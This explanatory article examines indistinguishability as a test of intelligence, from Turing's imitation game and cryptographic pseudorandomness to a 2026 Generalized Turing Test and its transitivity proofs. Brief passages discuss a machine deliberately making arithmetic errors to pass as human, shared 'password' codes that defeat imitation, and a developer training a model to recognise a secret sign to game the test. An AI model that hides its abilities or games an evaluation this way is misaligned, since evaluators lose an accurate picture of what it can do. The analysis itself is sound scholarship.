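# Distinguishability as a criterion for intelligence, and how artificial general intelligence could be recognised

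## What it means to judge intelligence by what can be told apart

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with broad, roughly human-level or better mental ability. Researchers and companies define it precisely in different ways, and they disagree about whether anyone has built one. One approach, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), is to judge a machine by whether a questioner can tell its typed answers from a person's. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues, 2026), from Tomaso Poggio's laboratory at MIT, extends the idea from people to any two systems that exchange messages.

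How to recognise AGI became a practical question in September 2026, when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. The company's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of the beginning of "the AGI era", and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), a review by the AGI Society, an association of researchers in the field, found that neither man had given a definition, a test or a threshold. That month the science journalist George Musser observed in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that AGI came several years ago by some older definitions, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties. Two people can therefore agree about everything a model does and still disagree about whether it is AGI. More data will not settle their disagreement. They need an operational definition, which specifies what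 to measure and what result shows that something has the property.

The American physicist Percy Bridgman made this way of thinking famous in 1927. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), he was partly motivated by his own laboratory work. He had created pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him, at which every existing gauge broke down, so he had to devise new ways of measuring them. Bridgman concluded that a concept means nothing more than the operations by which we measure it. On that view, the length of a table, measured with a ruler, and the distance to the moon, measured by timing a beam of light, are strictly two concepts. They may share a name because the two methods agree wherever both apply. Psychologists took up the idea enthusiastically. Edward Tolman, who studied problem-solving in rats, treated hunger as the time since the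 last feeding.

Few philosophers now accept Bridgman's strong claim that the procedure is the whole meaning of the word. If it were, nobody could sensibly ask whether the procedure is a good one. If hunger were defined as time since eating, for example, a sick rat that had refused food all day would be very hungry by definition. Later psychologists kept operational definitions as provisional tools, to be corrected when they conflicted with the rest of a concept's meaning. This weaker sense is the useful one for AGI, because a proposed test can fix what would count as success while critics remain free to argue that it misses something people mean by intelligence.

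### Turing's imitation game

Turing began by asking whether machines can think, but within a paragraph he replaced that question with a game. He reasoned that if ordinary usage fixes the meaning of "machine" and "think", the way to answer the question is to take an opinion poll, which he thought absurd.

The game has three players: a man (A), a woman (B) and an interrogator (C), who sits in another room, knows the other two only as X and Y, and must work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator. The woman tries to help, and her best strategy is probably to tell the truth, although saying she is the woman helps little because the man can say the same. All messages are typed, ideally over a teleprinter, so that the interrogator can't judge by tone of voice. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. Most later accounts,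 including the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, simplify the game so that the hidden players are a person and a machine, and the interrogator must say which is the machine.

The text-only channel separates physical from intellectual capacities, so a machine loses nothing by having no skin or voice, just as a man should lose nothing by being slower than an aeroplane. Typed questions can still cover almost any subject. In Turing's sample exchange, the interrogator requests a sonnet on the Forth Bridge (the witness declines, saying it never could write poetry), sets a chess problem, and asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. After half a minute the witness answers 105,621, but the correct answer is 105,721. Turing did not comment on the error, but it fits his point later in the paper that a machine playing the game well would make arithmetical mistakes on purpose, because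 perfect accuracy would reveal it as a machine.

A machine wins the game by resembling a person, which is not the same as being capable. Turing noted that a man pretending to be a computer would fail at once because his arithmetic is slow and inaccurate, and that a machine might likewise fail even if it thinks, because its thinking is very different from a person's. He called this objection "a very strong one" and answered only that it need not trouble us if a machine does manage to play well. A pass therefore counts in favour of intelligence, but little can be concluded from a failure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry treats even a pass as probabilistic evidence, which is stronger after many long sessions against skilled opponents and which later results can overturn.

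### Indistinguishability in computer science

Turing wrote that he had no intention of investigating the theory of his game. About three decades later, computer scientists developed such a theory for objects other than minds. The mathematician Avi Wigderson has traced it through cryptography, privacy and number theory. In *Imitation Games*, he gives the common principle that two things are the same if no reasonable test can tell them apart. Random numbers are the simplest case.

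Computer programs use random bits for simulations, sampling and encryption, but truly random bits are hard to produce. A pseudorandom generator is a deterministic algorithm that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a much longer one. The longer string cannot be truly random. A seed of 100 bits has 2<sup>100</sup> possible values, so a generator that stretches it to 1,000 bits can produce at most 2<sup>100</sup> of the 2<sup>1000</sup> strings of that length, and an observer with unlimited time could list them all and check whether a given string is among them. No real observer has unlimited time, so Goldreich (2008), in *Pseudorandom Generators*, defines a good generator as one whose output no efficient procedure can tell apart from true randomness.

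A distinguisher *D* is an algorithm that reads a string and outputs 1 or 0. Let *p*<sub>G</sub> be the probability that *D* outputs 1 on a string from the generator, and *p*<sub>U</sub> the probability that it does so on a truly random string. The generator is pseudorandom if the gap |*p*<sub>G</sub> − *p*<sub>U</sub>| is negligible for every efficient *D*. "Efficient" means that *D*'s running time is at most polynomial in the length of its input. "Negligible" means that, for every positive polynomial *q* in the seed's length, the gap stays below 1/*q* once the seed is long enough.

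We can restate this as a guessing game. Toss a fair coin to decide which kind of string *D* receives, and read an output of 1 as the guess "generator". The guess is then right with probability

½ *p*<sub>G</sub> + ½ (1 − *p*<sub>U</sub>) = ½ + ½ (*p*<sub>G</sub> − *p*<sub>U</sub>).

If *D* outputs 1 on 60% of generated strings and on 50% of random ones, it guesses correctly 55% of the time. Its advantage is the excess over one half, here 0.05. (The University of Toronto course notes *Lecture 4* use the word for the whole gap between the two percentages, here 0.1.) A generator is good if no efficient test has more than a negligible advantage against it.

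The definition is valuable because it lets the generator's output replace true randomness in any efficient use, including uses that nobody has thought of yet. If an efficient program that works well on truly random bits behaved noticeably differently on the generator's output, running the program and watching the result would be an efficient test that separates the two kinds of string. By definition, no such test exists. Goldreich contrasts this with the older practice of trying a generator on a fixed set of statistical tests, where passing gives no assurance that the generator will pass another test.

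*What is Intelligence?* (Mitropolsky, 2026) explicitly draws a parallel between intelligence and pseudorandomness, but the parallel is only partial. The guarantee for pseudorandom numbers requires the generator to pass every efficient test. In an imitation game, a particular judge asks particular questions for a limited time, so passing does not show that a machine could take a person's place in every task.

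### The judge and the allowed advantage

Whether two things are indistinguishable depends on who is judging. Goldreich gives the example of a coin that Alice flips and Bob must call before it lands. Watching with the naked eye, Bob is right half the time. With instruments that record the coin's motion and a computer fast enough to solve the equations before it lands, he may do much better. The coin's randomness is therefore relative to the observer's information and computing power. Similarly, a machine that an ordinary questioner takes for a person may be identified within ten minutes by someone who knows how such machines go wrong. Turing specified an "average interrogator" and did not elaborate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the interrogator's skill among several things he left open, along with the length of the questioning, the skill of the other hidden player and the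 number of sessions.

Anyone who runs a test must also choose how large an advantage the judge may have before the imitation counts as a failure. Turing's best-known figures are a forecast, not part of the game's rules. He expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. That is an advantage of 0.2 over guessing, so a machine could fulfil the forecast even if interrogators identified it correctly more than twice as often as they got it wrong.

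In computer science, the choice depends on the purpose. For general use, including cryptography, the advantage must shrink towards zero as the seed grows. If the aim is only to remove the randomness from an algorithm that is right at least two-thirds of the time, Goldreich explains that any gap *p*<sub>G</sub> − *p*<sub>U</sub> below one-sixth is small enough. The algorithm remains right on more than half of the seeds, so one can run it on every seed and take the majority answer. There is no comparable calculation for intelligence. Mitropolsky admits to not knowing the right constant and suggests that it might depend on how many rounds of conversation the judge gets.

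A strict threshold also takes many sessions to check. Over 100 sessions, a judge who guesses blindly will quite often score 45 or 55. Telling a true success rate of 51% from one of 50% takes something like 10,000 sessions.

### Comparison, generality and consciousness

Mitropolsky opens by asking how we will know when we have achieved AGI and how we can know which of two AI models is more intelligent. Answering one of these questions may not help answer the other. For example, someone could rank ten chess programs perfectly by strength even though none of them could write a letter.

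Level and breadth of ability can vary independently. Musser points out that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models were barely articulate but general, and for that reason Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, holds that AGI arrived with them. Others in the field set a higher standard for generality and disagree, and ranking models against one another would not resolve the dispute.

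A comparison does bear on generality when one party is already known to be general and the questioning is broad enough to show it. Turing's game meets both conditions, since the machine has to pass for a human being and the interrogator may raise any subject. If the machine imitates another machine instead, as in the test that Mitropolsky and colleagues propose, a pass shows only how the two systems compare. Turing described a game of that kind in passing. He argued that a digital computer with enough storage and speed, and the right program, can mimic any machine that moves between distinct states, so an interrogator could not tell the two apart. He used the example to show that digital computers are universal machines, and drew no conclusion about which of the two was more intelligent.

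Whether a system is conscious, in the sense that it feels anything at all, is a separate question. Agüera y Arcas complains that many people who now say "AGI" mean superhuman intelligence, or are really asking whether the machine has a soul. Similar confusion existed before the term did. In 1949 the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it had felt. Turing replied that, on the most extreme version of this view, the only way to be sure that another person thinks is to be that person, and that in practice we politely assume other people do. He did not deny that consciousness is mysterious, but he thought we could find out how well a machine played the imitation game without solving that mystery first.

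## The Generalized Turing Test: comparing two systems by imitation

On 30 March 2026, Dan Mitropolsky, a researcher in Poggio's laboratory, published a post on the laboratory's blog extending Turing's game to any two systems. The idea grew out of a conversation with the computer scientist Santosh Vempala, and Mitropolsky called it "perhaps the only definition of (relative) intelligence that one can come up with".

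A paper followed in May, written with Neumarker, Rimoldi, Hong and Poggio. Its first abstract presented indistinguishability as a "foundation for comparing intelligence". In a later version, the five authors wrote only that it could provide a meaningful signal for comparing agents, and added that agreement with existing benchmarks does not by itself establish that the test measures general intelligence. The later claim is much easier to defend, because a signal can be useful even if other things, such as writing style, also affect it. The earlier claim depends on the definition and the argument for it.

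### How the test runs

The Generalized Turing Test (GTT) involves two agents, A and B. An agent is anything that exchanges messages in turns and may act at random. An instance is one fresh run of it, with no memory of earlier runs. To find out whether A can pass for B, an experimenter repeats the following trial many times:

1. The experimenter starts an instance of B, the distinguisher, and tells it to work out whether an unknown partner is another instance of B.
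2. A fair coin decides the partner. On heads it is a second instance of B. On tails it is an instance of A, the imitator, which the experimenter has told to pass for B.
3. The distinguisher sends the first message, and the conversation continues until it is ready to decide or reaches a limit.
4. The distinguisher answers 1 for "same as me" or 0 for "different".

A real B receives only the distinguisher's opening message, while the imitator is told to behave like a B. B may therefore fail its own test, because an instance of B given that instruction might overdo it, as people do when asked to walk naturally.

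In Mitropolsky's original version, the distinguisher also knew that the alternative was A and that the odds were even, but in the later experiments it knew neither. This difference probably matters, because a distinguisher that knows the alternative is A can ask questions that A tends to get wrong.

Let *p*(A,B) be the probability that the distinguisher answers correctly. The distinguishing advantage, *d*(A,B), is the amount by which this exceeds one half. Now let *q* be the rate at which B accepts another B as its own kind, and *f* the rate at which it accepts A's imitation. The calculation is then the same as in the guessing game with random strings:

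*p*(A,B) = ½ *q* + ½ (1 − *f*) = ½ + ½ (*q* − *f*),

and therefore

*d*(A,B) = ½ (*q* − *f*).

Suppose B accepts other instances of itself in 90% of conversations and A's imitations in 70%. Then *p*(A,B) is 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60, and *d*(A,B) is 0.10. A fools B most of the time, but B still does better than chance because it accepts real Bs more often.

A passes if *d*(A,B) is no larger than a chosen threshold, ε. We then write A ≥ B and read it as "A is at least as intelligent as B". In the example, A passes if ε is 0.10 and fails if it is 0.05. A is strictly more intelligent, written A > B, if A passes against B but B does not pass against A. Checking this requires a second test with the roles exchanged. If A accepts itself in 95% of conversations and B's imitations in only 15%, then *d*(B,A) is 0.40. B fails at either threshold, so A > B at ε = 0.10.

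The definition does not guarantee that any two agents are comparable in this way, though Mitropolsky assumes they are. If one agent could write only Finnish and another only Welsh, each would immediately detect the other's imitation. Neither would pass, and the test would not show which was more intelligent.

The advantage can also be negative. Suppose B accepts other Bs in only 20% of conversations and A's imitations in 95%. Then *d*(A,B) is −0.375 and A easily passes the GTT. Yet B is wrong seven times out of eight, so an onlooker could tell the two kinds of partner apart seven times out of eight by reversing B's answers. The definition of pseudorandomness uses the absolute size of the gap, so by that definition this would be a clear failure of indistinguishability.

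### The argument from imitation to intelligence

Mitropolsky argues that if B cannot tell A's side of the conversation from another B's, then A can do everything B can do, at least from B's perspective. Mitropolsky also assumes that judges can only observe from the outside, so two situations that no observation can distinguish are the same. It follows that A is at least as able as B.

The premise about what A can produce has some merit. B can test its partner with any question it answers reliably, by comparing the partner's answer with its own. If B can solve a certain kind of equation and A can't, A risks being told apart from B. Imitating B can therefore require real ability, unlike putting on an accent.

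However, A needs only the abilities that B checks. B may write excellent Hungarian but never test its partner's. Some abilities, such as writing a large program, may take longer to demonstrate than the conversation lasts. Others have no single right answer for B to compare against. An agent can also be very good at something but poor at judging. If B is a superb prover of theorems but answers "same" whatever its partner does, then *q* and *f* are both 100% and the advantage is zero, so an agent that can only repeat "hello" would count as at least as intelligent as B.

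Mitropolsky goes further and infers that A's hardware must be as powerful as B's "in the sense of computability", which concerns what a machine could compute with unlimited time and memory. No finite number of conversations can establish this, because a large enough table of stored replies could reproduce them all.

The premise about observation depends on the words "by any means whatsoever". Mitropolsky supports it with an example from general relativity. No experiment inside a closed container can show whether the container is at rest in a gravitational field or accelerating through empty space. Time runs slow in the accelerating container, so it must also run slow in the gravitational field. This inference works because the principle covers every experiment possible inside the container. The GTT, however, covers only the questions that one judge happens to ask. The judge may therefore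 fail to distinguish two systems that differ, just as a colour-blind customer may fail to distinguish a red cloth from a green one.

Someone who accepts this point can still defend the test as a relative measure: A is as good as B, as far as B can tell. Mitropolsky's phrase "from B's perspective" suggests this reading. It gives the relation A ≥ B a clear meaning, but a much weaker one than "at least as intelligent". Another option is to use a better judge. The paper also defines a Universal Turing Test, in which a third agent asks the questions and A passes if that agent cannot tell A's imitation of B from the real B. Whether A passes then depends on the third agent's skill. To draw the kind of conclusion that Einstein drew, one would have to show that no possible judge could tell them apart.

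A judge could probably also observe more than conversation. Engineers can time a system's answers, measure how much electricity it uses and examine its internal workings. In *Turing++ Questions*, Poggio and Meyers (2016) had earlier wanted evidence of this kind, asking for models that match human physiology as well as human behaviour. They aimed to understand human intelligence rather than rank machines, so their proposal is compatible with the Generalized Turing Test. But their proposal assumes that systems that behave alike may still work differently, and that the difference matters to a science of intelligence.

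### Whether the test improves as it becomes well known

Tests with fixed questions lose their value once the questions and answers reach the internet, because they end up in the training data of later models. Mitropolsky calls this "dataset pollution" and argues that the GTT benefits from it. The more people write about the test, the better models may become at thinking of revealing questions and at imitating one another, so the test would reflect their abilities more closely.

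The GTT does avoid the usual form of the problem, because it has no answer key to leak and a distinguisher can make up new questions each time. The paper keeps this part of the claim when it describes the test as adaptive and independent of fixed benchmarks.

The further claim that publicity makes the test a better measure of intelligence is much less certain, and Mitropolsky offers no evidence for it. Besides good questions, training data contains many examples of how particular models write. An imitator can learn the phrases B uses most without acquiring B's ability in mathematics, and a distinguisher can learn to look for the same phrases. Both would get better at the test, but the results might depend increasingly on style.

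Published conversations also give newer models an advantage. A model trained in 2027 may have been trained on thousands of conversations with a model from 2025, while the older model was trained on none with the newer one. The newer model might therefore pass when imitating the older one, and the older one fail when imitating the newer, even if they were equally able. If a good result became commercially valuable, a developer could also train its model to recognise a sign that no rival knows.

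### How small an advantage is small enough

The choice of ε determines how much we can conclude from a pass. Suppose B accepts other Bs in 55% of conversations and A's imitations in 45%. B is then right 55% of the time with either kind of partner, so in a single conversation its advantage over tossing a coin is only 0.05.

Now suppose that a chat service uses either A, always imitating B, or B itself, and that we want to know which. We start many instances of B, let each have one conversation with the service, and take a majority vote. In *n* conversations we expect the number of correct votes to exceed half by *dn*. Chance typically moves the total by about ½√*n*. For the majority to be right 95% of the time, the expected excess has to be about 1.645 times the typical chance variation:

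*dn* = 1.645 × ½√*n*, which gives *n* ≈ 0.68/*d*<sup>2</sup>.

With *d* = 0.05, about 270 conversations are enough. The calculation assumes the votes are independent, so it would fail if all instances of B made the same mistakes about the same partner.

A simple majority doesn't work in the earlier example, where B accepted itself in 90% of conversations and A in 70%, because most votes would be for "same" in both cases. But if we hold 40 conversations and conclude that the partner is B only when at least 33 votes are for "same", we will be right about 95% of the time, whether the partner is A or B. A threshold of 0.10 would therefore let A pass as B's equal even though 40 conversations are usually enough to tell them apart.

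Cryptographers accept only a negligible advantage because any fixed ε above zero allows some pairs to pass that an observer could tell apart by repeating the test many times. Whether this matters depends on the use. A company can compare the experiences of a million customers, while a person who has only one conversation has no other results to combine.

Setting ε to zero creates a different problem. Through luck alone, a strict cut-off would fail nearly half of all perfect imitators.

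The size of an advantage also doesn't show whether the difference behind it is important. An advantage of 0.05 could come from an imitator that uses semicolons slightly more often than B, or from one that matches B perfectly in nine conversations out of ten and produces gibberish in the tenth. In the second case, if B always accepts its own kind, it accepts the imitator 90% of the time, and the advantage is ½ (1 − 0.9) = 0.05. A threshold that allows the first imitator therefore also allows the second.

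### Letting the imitator meet its target first

In the basic test, A has to know what B is like before the conversation begins. A model that finished its training before B existed may fail simply because it has never seen anything B wrote. Mitropolsky anticipated this problem in the original post, and the paper defines a version with an extra stage. A first talks to a fresh instance of B, called a specimen, and may ask it anything. The distinguisher does not see this conversation. The test then proceeds as before.

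Without the extra stage, B could use a password to make A fail. Suppose that every instance of B answers "heliotrope" when a partner asks for the password, and that B always asks for it when acting as distinguisher. An agent that doesn't know the word will fail however intelligent it is, so even a very simple program could stop a far more capable system from counting as its equal. If A can question a specimen of B first, it can ask for the password and repeat the answer later. An agent can therefore fail the basic test but pass the version with a specimen.

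In the other direction, the paper proves a limited guarantee. Suppose A passes the basic test at threshold ε<sub>1</sub>, and meeting the specimen changes A's behaviour in the test with probability at most ε<sub>2</sub>. Then A passes the version with a specimen at threshold ε<sub>1</sub> + ½ ε<sub>2</sub>. The extra term is ½ ε<sub>2</sub> because A is the partner in only half the trials, and at worst the distinguisher catches A every time its behaviour has changed. In practice, some language models imitated certain targets less well after meeting a specimen, even though an imitator could ignore whatever it learned.

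A more complex password would still work after the specimen stage. The distinguisher could send a random number and expect a reply computed from it with a secret key that all Bs share. The imitator could collect a hundred such replies from the specimen and still be unable to work out the next one. The paper leaves more sophisticated "password attacks" as an open problem for both the GTT and Turing's own test, where a human judge and a human witness could defeat any machine by agreeing on a code word beforehand.

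Passwords are an extreme case of a more general problem. Some unintelligent machines may be harder to imitate than many intelligent ones, as Hernández-Orallo, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues pointed out in *Turing Machines and Recursive Turing Tests* (2012). They related the difficulty to the length of the shortest program that reproduces the machine's behaviour. For example, a program that recites a million arbitrary digits has almost no intelligence, but it is very hard to copy after observing it briefly. So if A fails to imitate B, B may be more intelligent, or it may simply have more arbitrary detail for A to learn.

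### Limiting the number of rounds

More questions to the specimen before the test should help the imitator, and the distinguisher should do better if it can ask more questions during the test. A single number for *d*(A,B) doesn't show these effects, so the paper also defines versions in which the advantage depends on the number of rounds, *n*.

Let *n* be the number of questions the imitator, A, asks the specimen. A passes if B's advantage stays below some chosen function of *n*. If that function falls towards zero as *n* grows, a passing A becomes as hard to detect as we like once it has asked enough questions. This resembles the requirement for pseudorandom generators, with the number of questions in place of the length of the seed.

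When *n* counts the distinguisher's turns, the bound normally rises with *n*, because each answer may reveal the imitator. The largest possible advantage is one half, at which point B is always right. The paper treats a bound as interesting if it reaches one half only as *n* grows without limit. An imitator that meets such a bound may become easier to catch with more turns, but no fixed number of turns guarantees detection. This also handles the choice of ε better, since one can state how long A lasts under questioning without choosing a single cut-off.

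Counting rounds has a loophole, because an agent can put twenty questions into one message. The paper suggests also limiting the length of each message, and leaves the details to later work. Separate rounds still have some value without that limit, because an agent can choose its next question based on the last answer.

### Earlier tests and definitions

The paper describes a Turing test between arbitrary interacting systems as an idea that nobody had considered before, but Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed something close to this in a 2012 paper that it does not cite. In their imitation game, one machine tries to reproduce the behaviour of a randomly chosen Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and a judge scores the resemblance. In the simplest version, both machines receive the same strings of bits, and the judge only checks whether their answers match.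 They also suggested rating a population of machines from one-against-one games, as chess players are rated, but warned that the results might not form a consistent ranking.

Their judge was not the target, however. *Self-recognition in conversational agents* (Oktar, Okur and Turkan, 2020) is a closer precedent in that respect. It adapts the mirror test, which biologists use to find out whether an animal recognises its own reflection. A conversational agent has to decide whether the messages it receives come from another agent, a mimic or itself. The agent is the only judge, as in the GTT, but the aim is to test for a sense of self, not to compare intelligence by how well one system mimics another.

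The judge does not have to be an agent that anyone would want to test. Hernández-Orallo (2020) noted in *Twenty Years Beyond the Turing Test* that Turing's game resembles generative adversarial networks. In these systems, one neural network produces imitations of real data, such as photographs, and another learns to tell the two apart.

The meta-Turing test has a similar name to the GTT but measures something else. The computer scientist Toby Walsh worried that Turing's game rewards evasion, because a chatbot can change the subject or pretend to be a foreign child whenever a question is too hard. His paper *The Meta-Turing Test* (2017) therefore has humans and machines judge one another. To pass, a machine must consistently convince the humans that it is human and reliably spot the machines that the humans can spot. The second condition may be hard to meet. Qubit's *Az AI sem ismeri fel az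 AI-t a fordított Turing-teszten* (2026) reports an experiment in which seven chatbots acting as judges identified only 3 of 49 machines that had minimal instructions to pose as human.

Walsh did not require a machine to spot other machines that fool the humans. With that requirement, an improvement in one program could make another, unchanged program fail. The GTT does not prevent this kind of effect within a fixed group of agents, where an agent's average score depends on its opponents. The main difference, though, is that Walsh's machines always imitate people. His test therefore shows which machines can pass as human and can recognise those that cannot, but not whether one machine could pass for another. A machine much more able than any person could still fail it by imitating people poorly, just as in Turing's game.

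Kei-Sing Ng's *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) defines intelligence more broadly, as the ability to generate new examples of a concept from given ones. If someone shows a system several drawings in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company, and it produces more that judges cannot tell from the originals, it is intelligent with respect to that concept. Formally, one chooses a family of distinguishers, each of which gives every item a score between 0 and 1, and a rule for combining the scores. The system succeeds if, for every distinguisher in the family, the combined score of the originals and that of the new items differ by at most ε.

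Ng treats the Turing test as a special case in which the concept is human language and the distinguishers are people. The GTT fits the same scheme if the concept is "conversation by B", B is the only distinguisher, and the combined score is the rate at which B accepts its partners. Ng's difference is then |*q* − *f*|, which is twice the absolute value of *d*(A,B). Because Ng ignores the sign, an imitator that B accepts far more often than B accepts itself would fail Ng's test but pass the GTT.

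The two proposals also treat breadth differently. For Ng, intelligence is always relative to a concept. A pigeon that has learned to classify images of breast tissue is intelligent in that respect, and so is a program that relies on memory, if its output fits the concept. A more general intelligence can do this for a wider range of concepts, so anyone who applies the definition has to say which concepts they tested. The GTT has no such list, so its breadth depends on what B chooses to ask, and two judges may ask about very different things.

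Ng also identifies a limit that applies to the GTT. No distinguisher can verify a performance finer than its own margin of error. If A passes against B, A may be about as able as B or far more able, and further questioning by B may not reveal which. Swapping the roles shows whether B can pass for A, but B's failure would not show how much more able A is.

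## When pairwise imitation results add up to a ranking

If A is more intelligent than B, and B is more intelligent than C, people expect A to be more intelligent than C without another test. This property is called transitivity. For the Turing comparator, it means that whenever A ≥ B and B ≥ C, also A ≥ C. The definition of the Generalized Turing Test does not guarantee transitivity, and without it the results for separate pairs may not form a ranking.

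Representing a quantity with numbers also requires transitivity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, early theorists of measurement held that numbers can express length because "longer than" orders rigid rods the way "larger than" orders numbers. Suppose every agent had a single number for its intelligence, and A ≥ B held exactly when A's number was at least as large as B's. The comparator would then be transitive. A single trio in which A ≥ B and B ≥ C hold but A ≥ C does not therefore proves that no such numbers exist.

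If results don't carry over from one pair to another, an experimenter with nine agents has to test all 72 ordered pairs. If they do, the experimenter can place a tenth agent in the ranking with about four comparisons, starting from the middle. A developer who tests each new model only against its predecessor also needs results to carry over to conclude that the tenth generation could pass for the first.

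Mitropolsky hopes for a stronger result, in which agents fall into layers of equal intelligence and each can imitate every agent in the layers below. Transitivity alone would not guarantee this, because in some pairs neither agent can imitate the other, as with the agent that writes only Finnish and the one that writes only Welsh.

Any threshold above zero makes equality slightly intransitive, even for lengths. If each of three rods is half a millimetre longer than the last, neighbouring rods may look equal while the first and third differ by a visible millimetre. In the same way, advantages of 0.04 between A and B and between B and C could add up to 0.08 between A and C, which exceeds an ε of 0.05. We can allow for this by letting the threshold grow along the chain. The harder problem is that d(A,C) can be very large even when d(A,B) and d(B,C) are both zero.

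### A tempting proof and a counterexample

Transitivity seems to follow from the idea behind the test. If A can do everything B does, and B can imitate C well enough to fool C, then A should be able to imitate C too.

This argument fails if B never asks its partner to imitate C, because A needs only the abilities that B checks.

The argument can also fail when B does ask. B may be unable to tell A's imitation of C from another B's imitation of C, but C judges the test of A against C, and may notice a mistake that B overlooks.

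Three invented agents show how badly things can go wrong:

- A replies "hello" to every message. When it has to judge, it tosses a coin.
- B imitates C perfectly. As judge, however, it answers "not me" to everyone.
- C is an able conversationalist. It accepts other Cs in 95% of conversations and never accepts an agent that only says "hello".

B accepts other Bs in 0% of conversations and A's imitations in 0%, so d(A,B) = ½ (0 − 0) = 0 and A ≥ B. The same would be true of any agent in A's place. B imitates C perfectly, so d(B,C) = 0 and B ≥ C. But d(A,C) = ½ (0.95 − 0) = 0.475, close to the maximum of one half, so A fails against C at any reasonable threshold. C passes against A because A judges by coin toss, which cannot detect an imitation. Therefore A ≥ B and B ≥ C, but C > A.

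Using the absolute size of the gap, as cryptographers do, would not help, because B's two acceptance rates are equal. The problem is that d(A,B) depends on B's skill as a judge as well as on A's ability, as with the theorem prover that answers "same" to everyone. In the experiments, the language model GPT-5.4 had nearly the same habit as the invented B.

### Statistical imitation

In cryptography, a simple argument shows how indistinguishability carries across a chain of sources. *Lecture notes on Indistinguishability* (Reyzin, 2019) gives the standard version. Suppose a program running within a fixed time limit outputs 1 on 50% of the strings from one source, 52% from a second and 53% from a third. The gap between the first and third sources is 3 percentage points, which is the sum of the other two gaps. No program can produce a gap larger than that sum. So if no program within the time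 limit finds a gap above 2 points between the first and second sources, or above 1 point between the second and third, then none finds a gap above 3 points between the first and third.

That argument relies on the same class of judges assessing every pair of sources, but in the GTT the judge changes from B to C. It also relies on the middle source behaving the same way in both comparisons. B behaves normally when A imitates it, but in the other comparison B is imitating C.

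The paper on the Generalized Turing Test shows that transitivity does hold under a much stricter condition, statistical imitation. This condition compares the probability that A, imitating B, gives each possible next reply at some point in a conversation with the probability that B gives the same reply. The absolute differences between these probabilities are added up over all possible replies. If B would answer "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30%, and A would do so 68% and 32% of the time, the total is 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.04. A statistically imitates B to within ε if this total is at most ε on average, however the conversations are chosen.

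Those conversations include ones in which somebody has just asked for an imitation of C. In them, A must reply nearly as B would, and B replies nearly as C would. The differences add as they do for random strings, so if A is within ε<sub>1</sub> of B, and B is within ε<sub>2</sub> of C, then A is within ε<sub>1</sub> + ε<sub>2</sub> of C. This condition doesn't involve a judge, so a bad judge cannot affect the result. If A is the agent that says only "hello", it does not meet the condition for B, because B can imitate C and A cannot.

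However, nobody can check that two agents meet the condition. With a vocabulary of only 1,000 words there are 10<sup>300</sup> sequences of 100 words, and a difference might appear after just one of them, as it would if one agent responded to a secret password. Even a single conversation is hard to check, because agents that write 200-word replies will almost never produce the same reply twice, so we cannot estimate the probability of a reply by counting how often it occurs. Real models would probably fail the condition, since it allows no topic on which A and B differ much.

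### A theorem with weaker assumptions

The paper's main theorem asks for statistical closeness only when B acts as C in the role of judge. Its central idea is that one imitation game can contain another. B, while judging A, might ask its partner to imitate C, and then question and judge the partner just as C would. The theorem assumes the following:

- A passes against B at threshold α, and B passes against C at threshold β.
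- When B judges, it starts this inner game with probability at least ζ, and then behaves exactly like a B that has been told to act as C and to judge.
- A B acting as C in the judge's role is statistically within γ of a real C in that role.
- With probability at least 1 − δ, A imitates C directly at least as well as it does when first told to be B and then asked to be C.
- In conversations without the inner game, B judges at least as well as chance.

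Then A passes against C at the threshold

ε = α/ζ + β + γ + δ.

We can follow the proof with α = 0.01, β = γ = δ = 0.02 and ζ = 0.2. B starts the inner game in one conversation out of five. Let *P* be its success rate in those conversations. In the others it is right at least half the time, so its overall success rate is at least 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2*P*. Since A passes against B, the overall rate is at most 0.51, and therefore *P* is at most 0.55. Three replacements then turn the inner game into the ordinary test of A against C:

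1. A real C takes over from B as judge. Because B's behaviour in this role was within γ of C's, the success rate rises to at most 0.57.
2. The judge's partner is now either A or B, each imitating C. A real C takes B's place. B passes against C, so this adds at most β, and the rate is at most 0.59.
3. A stops pretending to be a B that is pretending to be C, and imitates C directly. This adds at most δ, so the rate is at most 0.61.

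The advantage d(A,C) is therefore at most 0.11. This threshold is much looser than 0.01 or 0.02, but it still rules out an imitator that C nearly always catches.

With ζ = 0.02 and everything else unchanged, the formula gives 0.5 + 0.06 = 0.56. No advantage can exceed 0.5, so the bound rules nothing out. B now starts the inner game in only one conversation out of 50. Even if B were right every time it did so, its overall success rate would rise by only 0.01, which is within α, so A could be hopeless at imitating C and still pass against B.

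The assumption about chance rules out a different kind of cancellation. If B were right in 70% of the inner games but in only 45% of the other conversations, its overall success rate at ζ = 0.2 would be 0.14 + 0.36 = 0.50. B would seem to be guessing, although it could often tell A's imitation of C from its own.

The paper suggests guaranteeing a chosen ε by making β, γ and δ at most ε/4, ζ at least ε, and α at most ε<sup>2</sup>/4. For ε = 0.1, A's advantage against B can then be at most 0.0025. An experimenter would need roughly 100,000 conversations to tell such a small advantage from zero, so checking the assumptions could take far more work than testing A against C directly.

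Mitropolsky's original post dealt with B's limits as a judge differently, by letting B talk to a fresh instance of itself during the test. B could ask this instance to act as C, show it the partner's imitation of C, and so get something like C's opinion without needing C. The post also assumes that every agent sometimes asks its partner to imitate each of the others, and that an agent's response to such a request does not depend on what came before. But Mitropolsky acknowledges that the proof describes what B could do, while a strict version would need B to actually do it often enough.

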